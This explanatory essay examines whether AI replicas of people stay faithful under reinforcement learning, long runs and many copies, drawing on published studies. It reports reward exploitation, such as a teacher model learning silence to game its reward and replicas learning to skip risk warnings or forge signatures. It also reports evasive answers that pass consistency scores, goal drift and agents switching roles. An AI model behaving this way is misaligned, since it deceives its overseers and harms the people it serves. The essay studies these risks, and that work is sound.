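This sort of failure can be hard to notice because it often looks like good behaviour. If Martin, the financial adviser, is honest only because he fears gossip, a replica built on an honest Assistant might still tell the dying client the truth. The client would be better off, but anyone using the replica to predict Martin's behaviour would get the wrong answer.

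### What a reward does to an imitation

An engineer who has a reasonable imitation may still want it to close more sales or please more customers. Reinforcement learning can do this, but it could also make the replica unrecognisable. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original imitation. For a given request, let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the imitation gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after further training. If *R*(*y*) is the reward for the answer, training tries to maximise:

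$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the imitation. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a lower β lets the replica move further from the imitation to increase the reward.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so *R*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives:

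$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose Martin leaves out a risk warning 1% of the time when he is in a hurry, and his replica has learned to do the same. Skipping the warning leads to more sales, so its reward is 5 higher than the reward for giving it. With β at 1, skipping the warning has a weight of 0.01 × *e*⁵, or about 1.48, and giving it has a weight of 0.99. The trained replica therefore skips the warning 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%, of the time.

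| β | Factor that multiplies the shortcut's weight | How often the trained replica takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 11.0% |
| 1 | 148 | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The penalty is working as designed here. With β at 1, leaving the replica unchanged would score 0.05, always taking the shortcut would score 0.39, and taking it 60% of the time scores 0.91, the maximum. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a rare lapse can become a habit without anyone teaching the replica a new behaviour.

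*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update on evidence. The imitation supplies the starting probabilities, and the factor exp(*R*/β) acts as the likelihood, as the probability of an email did when the model was inferring what sort of person Ruth is. Training on sales therefore has the same effect on Martin's replica as evidence that is 148 times more likely if an adviser skips warnings than if he gives them. But this evidence is about what sells rather than about Martin, who hasn't changed.

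Reinforcement learning is risky when it happens to reward the person's worst behaviour. But it hardly changed Olmo's values, and a reward for correct sums would give Martin's replica no reason to skip a warning.

### Why staying close may not be enough

The shortcut above is something Martin really does, but Cohen and colleagues are more worried about things he would never do that his imitation cannot rule out. Suppose Martin would never forge a signature, and the imitation gives forgery a probability of 0.5%. Imitation learning barely penalises this, because it mostly rewards the model for giving high probability to what Martin did. If a trained replica also forges 0.5% of the time, its KL divergence from the imitation is zero, but its KL divergence from Martin is infinite, because it sometimes does what he never does. Staying close to an imitation therefore does not guarantee staying close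 to the person, even when the imitation predicts the person well.

New situations make this worse, because even an ideal imitator must assign some probability to the person behaving differently after an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues consider the case in which the person then starts pursuing the reward by any available means. If describing this change takes Δ extra bits, a policy that switches to the new behaviour has a total KL divergence from the imitation of at most about Δ bits. This divergence arises only at the switch, and the replica can then pursue the reward for as long as it runs. If the divergence is below the limit on KL divergence, the limit will not prevent the switch, however decently the person has behaved in the past.

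The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. Mixtral played both a teacher and a student in conversation, and the teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation, measured in nats. With a limit of 10 nats, a model can always show a behaviour that the original would show in about one of every 22,000 conversations.

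The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, apparently more than the teacher could reliably get by talking. Most of the teacher's divergence from the original model came in the first few turns, because the original model also predicted more silence once both sides had fallen silent. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time when it compared transcripts.

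In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the teacher was silent at least as often, although its average divergence per word was lower. An engineer who limits how far a replica may depart from its source person in each message could therefore miss one large change that affects every later message. Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total divergence.

The experiment produced a silent teacher, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. It also did not test one step of the argument, which is that strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple to describe. But it does show that a real model can find a behaviour its demonstrators would hardly ever have shown, while staying within what looks like a tight limit.

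The penalty is still worth having. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it. Removing the penalty gave better results when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic about answers it might be overrating. Making a model more conservative before reinforcement learning may be less useful than it sounds. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that models exploited the reward more after more conservative training, though it compared only three settings.

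### Asking the person for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the replica's distance from the cautious imitator described earlier, which asks the person for help when plausible hypotheses about them disagree. They prove that, with high probability, a limit on distance from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on distance from the person, so if Martin would never forge a signature, neither would the replica. The proposal is untested because nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate this imitator.

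*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that asks for help but most of the time doesn't imitate anyone. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a huge loss, −*L*, that has never happened. Experience makes this loss look very unlikely in familiar situations, but it becomes plausible again in a new one. When the predicted value falls to −1, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. If *L* is 100 and ordinary work earns close to 1, the agent hands over control once it predicts about a 2% chance of ending up with the loss permanently.

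The agent provably meets two conditions: it eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time, and it does nothing simple and unprecedented until a mentor has done it. Like the earlier result, these are theoretical results about an ideal learner.

If Ruth were the mentor, such an agent would probably refer the county's offer to her. But in everyday work it would maximise its reward, and it might run the food bank quite differently from the way she would. It could be safe without being a replica, because it could avoid everything Ruth would never do and still do many things she wouldn't choose.

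### Rewarding fidelity

A more direct approach is to reward the replica for staying in character. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that played a patient, a student or an ordinary conversation partner. Each persona had a written description *P*. After each of the model's lines *r*ₜ, a larger model judged whether the line was consistent with the description, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score for a conversation of *T* lines is the average:

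$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Reinforcement learning raised this score by 58.5% for ordinary conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, compared with the original model. It also did better than supervised fine-tuning. The score stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns, and human raters confirmed the improvement. A simulated patient trained this way is less likely to recover after a few kind words, so reinforcement learning can weaken the Assistant's cheerful defaults instead of adding to them.

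However, the reward compares the model with a description, and a judge can accept many lines as consistent with it. If Ruth's description includes valuing independence, a replica could pass whether it accepted or refused the dairy's refrigeration, provided it sounded independent. The reward also treats a persona as fixed. Suppose Ruth learns that the county has never missed a delivery and begins to soften. A replica that softened for the same reason might lose reward, although it would be behaving more like her. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise such justified changes.

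Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) later interviewed this model and seven other kinds of persona agent in *PICON*. Each interview had 50 questions, many of which followed up on earlier answers. They also interviewed 63 real people in the same way.

| | Answers that contradicted nothing said earlier | Answers that addressed the question |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 94% | 86% |
| Model trained for consistency | 96% | 20% |
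| Prompted twins of survey respondents | 98% | 38% |

The model trained for consistency contradicted itself slightly less often than people did, but usually because it hadn't answered the question. When Kim and colleagues asked again for basic facts, such as year of birth, in a new session, only 31% of its answers matched its earlier ones.

The comparison doesn't establish that the model had learned to earn its reward by saying nothing definite, like the silent teacher. The prompted twins were also evasive without this training, and the model was small and had been trained for conversations very different from an interrogation. But the result does show that a consistency score can miss evasiveness, since a replica that never says anything definite has little to contradict.

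### When rewards could bring a replica closer

Reinforcement learning would have a better chance of copying Ruth's motivations if the reward came from her. Suppose her replica would refuse the county's offer 20% of the time, but Ruth says she would refuse. If matching her choice earns 3 more units of reward and β is 1, the replica's probability of refusing rises to about 83%, which corrects the underlying model's guess about her. If the engineer instead has outside raters reward whatever sounds most reasonable, and they prefer acceptance by the same margin, the probability falls to about 1%, which makes the wrong guess nearly permanent.

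One answer about the county would teach the replica little about anything else. Ruth would need to judge many choices that her emails don't cover, especially ones where she disagrees with the Assistant. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that the options she chooses between should reflect clearly different values. If she chose between two polite refusals, the replica would mostly learn which wording she likes.

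If Ruth can write out what she would do, fine-tuning on her answers is simpler than training with rewards, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest it is also more reliable. Rewards make more sense where judging is easier than demonstrating. For example, she could read a month of simulated negotiations and mark where the replica gave away something she would have kept. An engineer could then train a reward model on her judgments, but the reward model would contain mistakes that the replica could learn to exploit during further training. A fairly high β would limit the damage, as would having the replica ask Ruth about unfamiliar cases.

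Abdulhai and colleagues leave real-world data to future work, so their results don't show how well the method would work with a real person. The method also requires the person's cooperation. When a company keeps a replica of a former employee, the company chooses the rewards, and it may well reward the replica for serving the company's interests in that person's voice.

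## What happens when a replica runs for longer or faster

A replica that acts like Ruth at first may still come to act less like her, because each decision it makes changes the situations it faces next. Say it mistakenly promises a supermarket that the charity will collect surplus food at midnight. Ruth has never made such a promise, so her emails contain nothing about finding a night driver or apologising for a missed collection, and the replica has to guess. A bad guess leads to a situation even less like those in the record, where the replica is more likely to guess badly again.

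### How mistakes accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the replica's error rate in the situations that Ruth herself would meet, and *T* the number of decisions it makes in a row. Let *J* be the total cost of those decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result like this:

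$$J(\text{replica}) \leq J(\text{Ruth}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation of the square. The replica makes its first mistake at decision *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). In the worst case it never recovers, and gets that decision and all the later ones wrong, at a cost of *T* − *t* + 1. The expected cost is therefore:

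$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon (1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} (T - t + 1) \leq \min(T,\; T^2 \varepsilon)$$

With an error rate of 0.001, the numbers are:

| Decisions in a row | Expected mistakes if each one stands alone | Expected mistakes if the replica never recovers from its first | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 10,000 |

If the replica never recovers, ten times as many decisions can lead to about 75 times as many mistakes. Real work is usually more forgiving, since a supplier who receives a strange order will probably query it. Ross and colleagues capture this with a second bound:

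$$J(\text{replica}) \leq J(\text{Ruth}) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong decision could add to the total cost if Ruth took over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the extra cost over 100 decisions is at most 0.1 instead of 10. But ε is now the error rate in the situations the replica itself brings about, and Ruth's old emails provide little information about those.

Ross and colleagues get the missing data from the person being imitated. In their method, DAgger, they let the imitator act, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data and retrain. After several rounds, the data cover the imitator's typical mistakes. This worked better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. To train the replica this way, Ruth would have to explain how she would get out of a promise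 she'd never have made. Her answers would help much less with mistakes that nobody can undo. If the replica gives a donor the clients' names, Ruth can't take them back, and *u* may be as large as *T*.

Later theory shows that imitation can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth without corrections. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which an engineer would use on Ruth's emails. They proved that the imitator's shortfall in reward grows only in proportion to *T* if the model can represent the person's behaviour exactly, the model uses the same weights for every decision, and the person always does the same thing in the same situation. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall as a share of the possible reward.

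A language model meets the condition about weights, but Ruth may answer the same dilemma differently a month later. Foster and colleagues show that when a person varies like this, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A model also probably couldn't represent her exactly, because her decisions depend on phone calls and visits that the replica has no record of.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when no available model matches Ruth exactly. Suppose the closest one differs from her by a small amount δ over a whole run, on a standard measure of distance. Next-token training can instead pick a model whose distance from her grows in proportion to δ*T*. They prove that every training method that adds up a score for each token has this problem in the worst case.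 Other methods could avoid it in principle, but would take an impractical amount of computation.

Errors can grow even faster in physical control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a robot's errors can grow as fast as 2 to the power of *T*, but this result concerns smooth movements and is a poor guide to how errors grow when a replica writes emails.

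All these results are theorems about what can happen, and they count any departure from the person as an error, even one unrelated to goals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats the assumption of steady, independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law. Long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. If that holds for replicas, a low average error rate over a month of trials would give only limited reassurance about the next year.

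### How far personas drift

Researchers have also measured drift directly, mostly within single conversations. A prompted replica that starts each conversation afresh cannot carry drift from one to the next. Drift is a greater danger for a replica that works through a single long history or keeps a memory, as an agent running a food bank would have to.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a paper from September 2026, prompted four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. The researchers compared several ways of keeping the student in character:

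| Added to the conversation | Score after 4 turns | Score after 28 turns | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| A two-sentence reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full persona description | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instructions correcting specific behaviour | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

None of these methods stopped the drift. It also made no overall difference whether the researchers repeated the reminder or description on a fixed schedule or only after a monitor detected drift.

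The students became more attentive and less distractible. This would fit a return to the Assistant persona, though Leins and colleagues did not measure that directly. They cite earlier work in which models eventually returned to their default way of responding. One proposed cause is that the model attends less to the persona description as the conversation gets longer. That would affect prompted replicas most, since fine-tuning stores the character in the weights.

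Their earlier work also found that a model may keep describing its persona correctly when asked, even while it shows less of that persona in open conversation. An engineer who asked Ruth's replica every month whether independence mattered might therefore keep hearing "yes" and miss a change in how it negotiates. However, the symptoms are closer to style than to goals, and a model played the friend too. A real student, like the model, might show fewer symptoms as a chat goes on.

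The most effective method steers each persona back to its own behaviour at turn 4. If a replica starts with the wrong values, as many of Atif and colleagues' personas did, these corrections would help preserve those values.

The Assistant persona drifts too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models as they played 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. They then subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average for the default Assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant axis, measures how Assistant-like a model's current state is. They also simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

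Some of this movement may be a reaction to the user's latest message. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A change of subject might therefore bring the model back. Requests to write in a particular voice also tended to move the model away from the Assistant, so a replica may be some distance from that persona most of the time without having drifted.

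Distance from the Assistant is still a risk, because it correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often a model then complied with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, without hurting performance on tests of ability, by keeping activations from falling below a typical Assistant value on the axis. They designed this method to protect the Assistant, so using it on Ruth's replica might remove some of her character along with the drift.

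### Whether agents keep their goals

Work on agents comes closer to motivation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment portfolio and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails from colleagues and investors that favoured the other goal, but none contained an order to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

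When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. So the agents moved towards what the people writing to them wanted, whichever goal they had started with. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced this shift, and the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

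In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models over 30 simulated quarters, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued its mistakes, and others identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across these takeover tests.

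This is a practical problem for anyone who keeps a replica for years. A company that moves Ruth's replica to a better model will probably keep its work history, and the new model may treat the old one's drift as a pattern to follow. *The Horizon Gap* notes that an agent may also silently lose information when it compresses its history to save space. If the lost passage was Ruth's rule about clients' names, nothing in the compressed history would show that it was missing.

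The agents' goals came from a few sentences of instruction, so these experiments test whether a model keeps a goal, not whether it could have acquired one from a person's emails. They are also short, since an agent can get through thirty simulated quarters in a single session.

### Drift or a change of mind

Suppose a replica of Ruth opposes the county's takeover at first, but starts to favour it after three years. Ruth may have changed her mind too, so this isn't necessarily drift. The replica's faithfulness depends on whether it is supposed to match Ruth as she was three years ago or as she is now.

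The simplest standard is that the replica should stay like Ruth as she was when recorded. This suits someone who wants to consult that version of her, and an engineer can test for it by repeating old questions and checking that the answers haven't changed.

Employees who ask Allaire's bot about a deal presumably want to know what he would decide today, so for them the bot should match him as he is now. Such a replica needs regular updates, and it can fail by changing too little. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the agents' system prompt after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the other models mostly switched to the new one. If Ruth came to support the county's plan and an engineer rewrote the prompt to reflect this, a replica with a long history of opposing the plan might keep opposing it.

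A third standard is who the person would have become. It applies when the person has died or left, or when the replica has had experiences that the person hasn't. If Ruth's replica sees the county deliver on time for three years, softening may be the faithful response, because Ruth might have softened too.

Nobody can observe how Ruth would have responded to the replica's experiences, but while she is available, the engineer can partly test whether its change of mind is legitimate. The engineer could show her the delivery reports that the replica has read and ask whether they change her mind. The replica's change looks legitimate if she changes her mind for the reason it gave, but it has probably drifted if she is unmoved. Li and colleagues' results suggest that many replicas would instead keep opinions that the person would change, because their models too often predicted that new facts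 would leave an opinion unchanged.

### Whether imitation can capture how a person learns

A replica would have to learn as Ruth does to become what she would have become. Discussing Wyeth's plan to upload people by imitation, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person but doubted that it could capture how the person figures things out over weeks and months.

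*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) explains the objection with an invented man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But it cannot imitate the learning that changes him over that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that is absent from the training data.

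When Joe learns, his brain changes. A neural network's equivalent is a change to its weights, but a replica's weights are normally fixed once training ends. To keep matching Joe, the replica would have to reproduce years of these changes using only its temporary activations and the text in its context. Byrnes compares this to training a network on the record of another program learning an Atari game over a million rounds, then freezing the network and expecting it to keep improving as the other program would.

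Byrnes also imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model would fail because each concept depends on several others, and the model would have to make sense of them all again, in a limited number of steps, for every word it writes.

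One commenter replied that a model can leave notes for itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it would later understand quickly. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer. Another commenter thought the argument applied to the transformer, the standard design for language models, but would not apply to a design with a suitable kind of lasting memory. Others pointed to new methods that turn a document directly into a small change in a model's weights.

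Byrnes doesn't rule out AI systems that keep learning, but says the learning would then come from whatever program updates the weights rather than from imitating a person. This matters for motivation because that program might have its own objective. In the discussion with Wyeth, Byrnes imagined a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were kind to the ghosts. If it then learns by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind.

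Wyeth agreed that current imitation is not good enough, but argued that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn too. Wyeth's replica would still be trained only to match the person, including how the person changes. That requires an efficient method for continual learning, which Wyeth regards as an open problem that developers of advanced AI will have to solve anyway.

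Both sides argue from how the systems work, and neither has measured a replica learning over years. The dispute is mostly about gaining new knowledge, which may be a harder problem than the one Ruth's replica faces. Five more years at the food bank might teach Ruth few new concepts and still change what she cares about. Even a replica that learns very well could draw different lessons from those years than she would.

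An engineer could test this by training a replica on the first ten years of her emails, feeding it the messages she received over the next five, and checking whether its decisions change as hers did. The underlying model's training data would have to contain no other information about those later years.

### Running faster than the person

Speed alone does not change a replica's character, because the same model with the same input has the same chance of giving each answer however fast the computer runs. But a faster replica does more between conversations with its source person. At 100 times Ruth's speed, it would do a century of her work in a year. The drift studies did not vary speed, so claims about its effects rest on argument.

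Suppose Ruth reviews the replica's work once a week. It makes 100 decisions between reviews if it works at her pace, and 10,000 if it works at 100 times her pace. If its error rate is 0.001 and every decision after its first mistake is also wrong until the next review, it would average about five mistakes a week at her pace and about 9,000 at the faster one. Even if one mistake never led to others, she would have to find about ten among 10,000 decisions each week at the faster pace, instead of about one every ten weeks.

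The replica could stop after every 100 decisions and wait for her, but then it would hardly be faster than she is. Waiting only in unfamiliar cases would save time, but the replica may no longer recognise those cases once what it treats as normal has drifted.

Ruth's motivations also depend on other people. Her trustees tell her when she is being stubborn, and volunteers leave if she treats them badly. If a trustee took a day to reply to the replica, it would have done 100 days' work in the meantime, so it would probably go ahead without the reply or ask another AI system.

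There is a little evidence on how models change without a human partner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also describes the view that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. Ruth's replica would then more likely converge on the Assistant's character than on Ruth's. But Llama 2 is an old model, and its conversations were far shorter than a century of work.

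After a century, it would also be unclear what the replica should be like. Wyeth argues that there may be no right answer to copy when imitating someone for a thousand years, because no human has lived that long. Ruth could not say what a hundred years of running the food bank would do to her. An operator could avoid the question by restoring the replica to a saved copy every week, but the replica would then lose everything it had learned along with any drift.

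## What happens when a replica runs in many copies

An operator who can restore Ruth's replica from a saved copy can also run a thousand copies at once. Even if each copy is as faithful to her as the first, the group can go wrong in ways that a single replica would not. The copies make the same mistakes together and have far more chances to do something rare, and the operator decides which of them keep running.

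### Shared mistakes

Say the operator asks every copy how many parcels the food bank will need next winter, and averages the answers. Let σ² be the variance of one copy's error and ρ the correlation between any two copies' errors. Each error then has a part that all the copies share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over *N* copies shrinks only the second part:

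$$\text{variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for panels of AI judges. If ρ is 0.9, a thousand copies have a variance of 0.9001σ², so their typical error is only about 5% smaller than a single copy's. If their errors were independent, it would be 97% smaller. The thousand copies are therefore as accurate as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), or about 1.11, independent ones.

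The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If the replica has inferred Ruth's goal incorrectly, every copy has the same wrong goal, and adding copies doesn't correct it. The trustees would learn little more from a unanimous vote to accept the county's offer than they did from the first copy's answer.

A correlation of 0.9 is plausible. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had each model judge the same answers ten times. The ten ratings were equivalent to 1.12 independent ratings for the model whose ratings were most correlated, and 1.81 for the model whose ratings were least correlated.

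Letting the copies talk to each other can make their answers less varied. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), up to 30 copies of a small model answered questions and then revised their answers. On hard maths problems, 30 copies produced the equivalent of about six different answers when they worked alone, but only 1.8 when they saw each other's. On multiple-choice questions, nearly all the copies agreed before any discussion. Only teams that mixed different models avoided this limit on variety.

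Larger models also tend to act alike. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance on any given day that Ruth's replica will give a persistent caller a client's name. With one copy, this would happen about once in three years, and a week of testing would almost certainly miss it. If *p* is the daily chance for one copy, the chance that at least one of *N* independent copies does it today is:

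$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Copies | Independent copies they are worth, if ρ is 0.9 | Chance that at least one gives out a name today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.11 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 63.2% |

Extra copies therefore add a lot of risk and hardly any reliability. If the copies' lapses are correlated too, a thousand copies still average one leak a day, but the leaks come in bunches. A caller who finds an argument that works on one copy can try it on the others.

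Such lapses are difficult to test for, because seeing even one example of a very rare failure can take an impractical number of trials (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how likely each test request was to produce the bad behaviour, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that requests after release resemble the test requests, so it would not help much with something like the county's offer.

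### Selection among copies

Suppose Martin's firm runs 1,000 copies of his replica, each with its own memory of past clients. Ten of them have started leaving out risk warnings, and each of those sells 20% more than a copy that gives the warnings. Every month the firm closes some copies and duplicates others, memories included, so that each group's share of the copies matches its share of that month's sales. The ratio of copies that omit the warnings to copies that give them then grows by 20% a month. Copies that omit them make up about 8% of the total after one year, 45% after two and 88% after three.

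The firm has not retrained any copy, and each honest copy still behaves as it did at the start. But the population as a whole now resembles Martin less, much as a single replica would after reinforcement learning on sales.

This can happen only if the copies differ in lasting ways that duplication preserves. If they all have the same weights and prompt and no memory, the copy that sold best this month was just lucky, and duplicating it produces the same replica again. Separate memories, prompts or rounds of fine-tuning create differences that an owner can select for. Users can select too, for instance by taking their questions to whichever copy of Allaire's bot tends to approve their plans.

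### Replicas of different people

An owner might try to avoid shared mistakes by building replicas of several people, say Ruth, her deputy and her trustees. This works only if the replicas differ as much as the people do. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by prompting each of eight models to play 1,144 invented people, described by 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies. They compared the invented people's answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 real Americans.

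One of their measures, coverage, is the share of real people for whom at least one simulated person gave answers about as similar as those of their nearest human neighbours. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.80, and most produced a few tight clusters of answers, whereas the humans' answers were spread out. Adding more personas barely helped. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse.

Training models specifically to play characters reduced coverage in both cases studied. After a Llama model was fine-tuned on characters from literature, its coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and 83.7% of its answers were the middle option. With similar training, a Qwen model's coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56, and a version that also had reinforcement learning scored 0.38.

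The result depends on the task. The same fine-tuned Llama model gave a wider range of answers than any other model when judging moral dilemmas. But its personas' political views explained almost none of that variety, so its simulated conservatives and liberals did not reliably disagree.

Models that followed their personas closely exaggerated the assigned traits. Simulated people assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six standard deviations, and psychologists describe a gap of two as huge. A replica of a slightly stubborn trustee might therefore be far more stubborn than the trustee.

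None of the eight models was a leading commercial one, and the profiles were lists of attributes, which contain much less information than fifteen years of emails. Still, the trustees' replicas might be a poor check on Ruth's, because the same underlying model would fill the gaps in all of them.

### When agents deal with each other

Groups of agents can also develop habits that no single agent shows when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents built on the same model meet in random pairs and each choose a letter. The agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't, and each could remember only its last five meetings. Nobody told them they belonged to a group, yet the whole population settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds.

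The choice of letter was biased. When the only options were Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting and 48.7% in their second, which is consistent with having no preference. In the third, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to their history. An agent that had failed to match once with each letter next chose M 55% or 85% of the time, depending on which letter it had tried first. Further meetings reinforced M's small advantage until the group agreed.

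The researchers then added agents that always chose the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter.

Critics argued that these results could not be told apart from data leakage, in which models repeat patterns from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks how the group's preference arose among agents that had none at first. Either way, the preference was for a letter rather than a value, so the experiment doesn't show that Ruth's copies would change what they care about. It is still a reason to test them together as well as one at a time.

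A hiring experiment bears more directly on values. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four agents with different roles score CVs over five rounds and read each other's assessments. For two of the rounds, the researchers instructed one agent to favour candidates according to ethnic and gender stereotypes. The bias spread to the other agents and persisted after they removed the instruction. If someone manipulated one of Ruth's copies in this way, shutting down that copy might not remove the bias from the others.

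Using a different model for each agent didn't solve the problem, although Bertalanič and Fortuna had found that mixed teams were less correlated. These results are compatible because a team can give more varied answers to exam questions and still pick up a bias from one member.

An agent can also take on the role of the agent it is talking to. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's agent, on tasks such as booking a hotel room. In some, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed packages to the hotel's agent. Depending on the model and the task, this kind of role switch happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, typically after seven or more turns. Models that reasoned before answering still switched roles in 32.8% of conversations on average.

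About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, so an owner who only counted deals would not have noticed the problem. Telling the agent to represent only the customer reduced the problem without removing it, while requiring replies in a fixed structure cut the rate to 9%. These were 2025 models with a few sentences of assigned identity, and GPT-5, among the newest, did best. A replica with a richer character might keep it better. But if Ruth's replica negotiates with a supplier's agent, that agent may influence it in a way that a human supplier would not.

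### Older arguments about copied minds

Long before language models could imitate anyone, people asked what would happen if someone could copy a mind. They usually imagined a whole brain emulation, a running copy of a scanned brain like the one in Wyeth's thought experiment.

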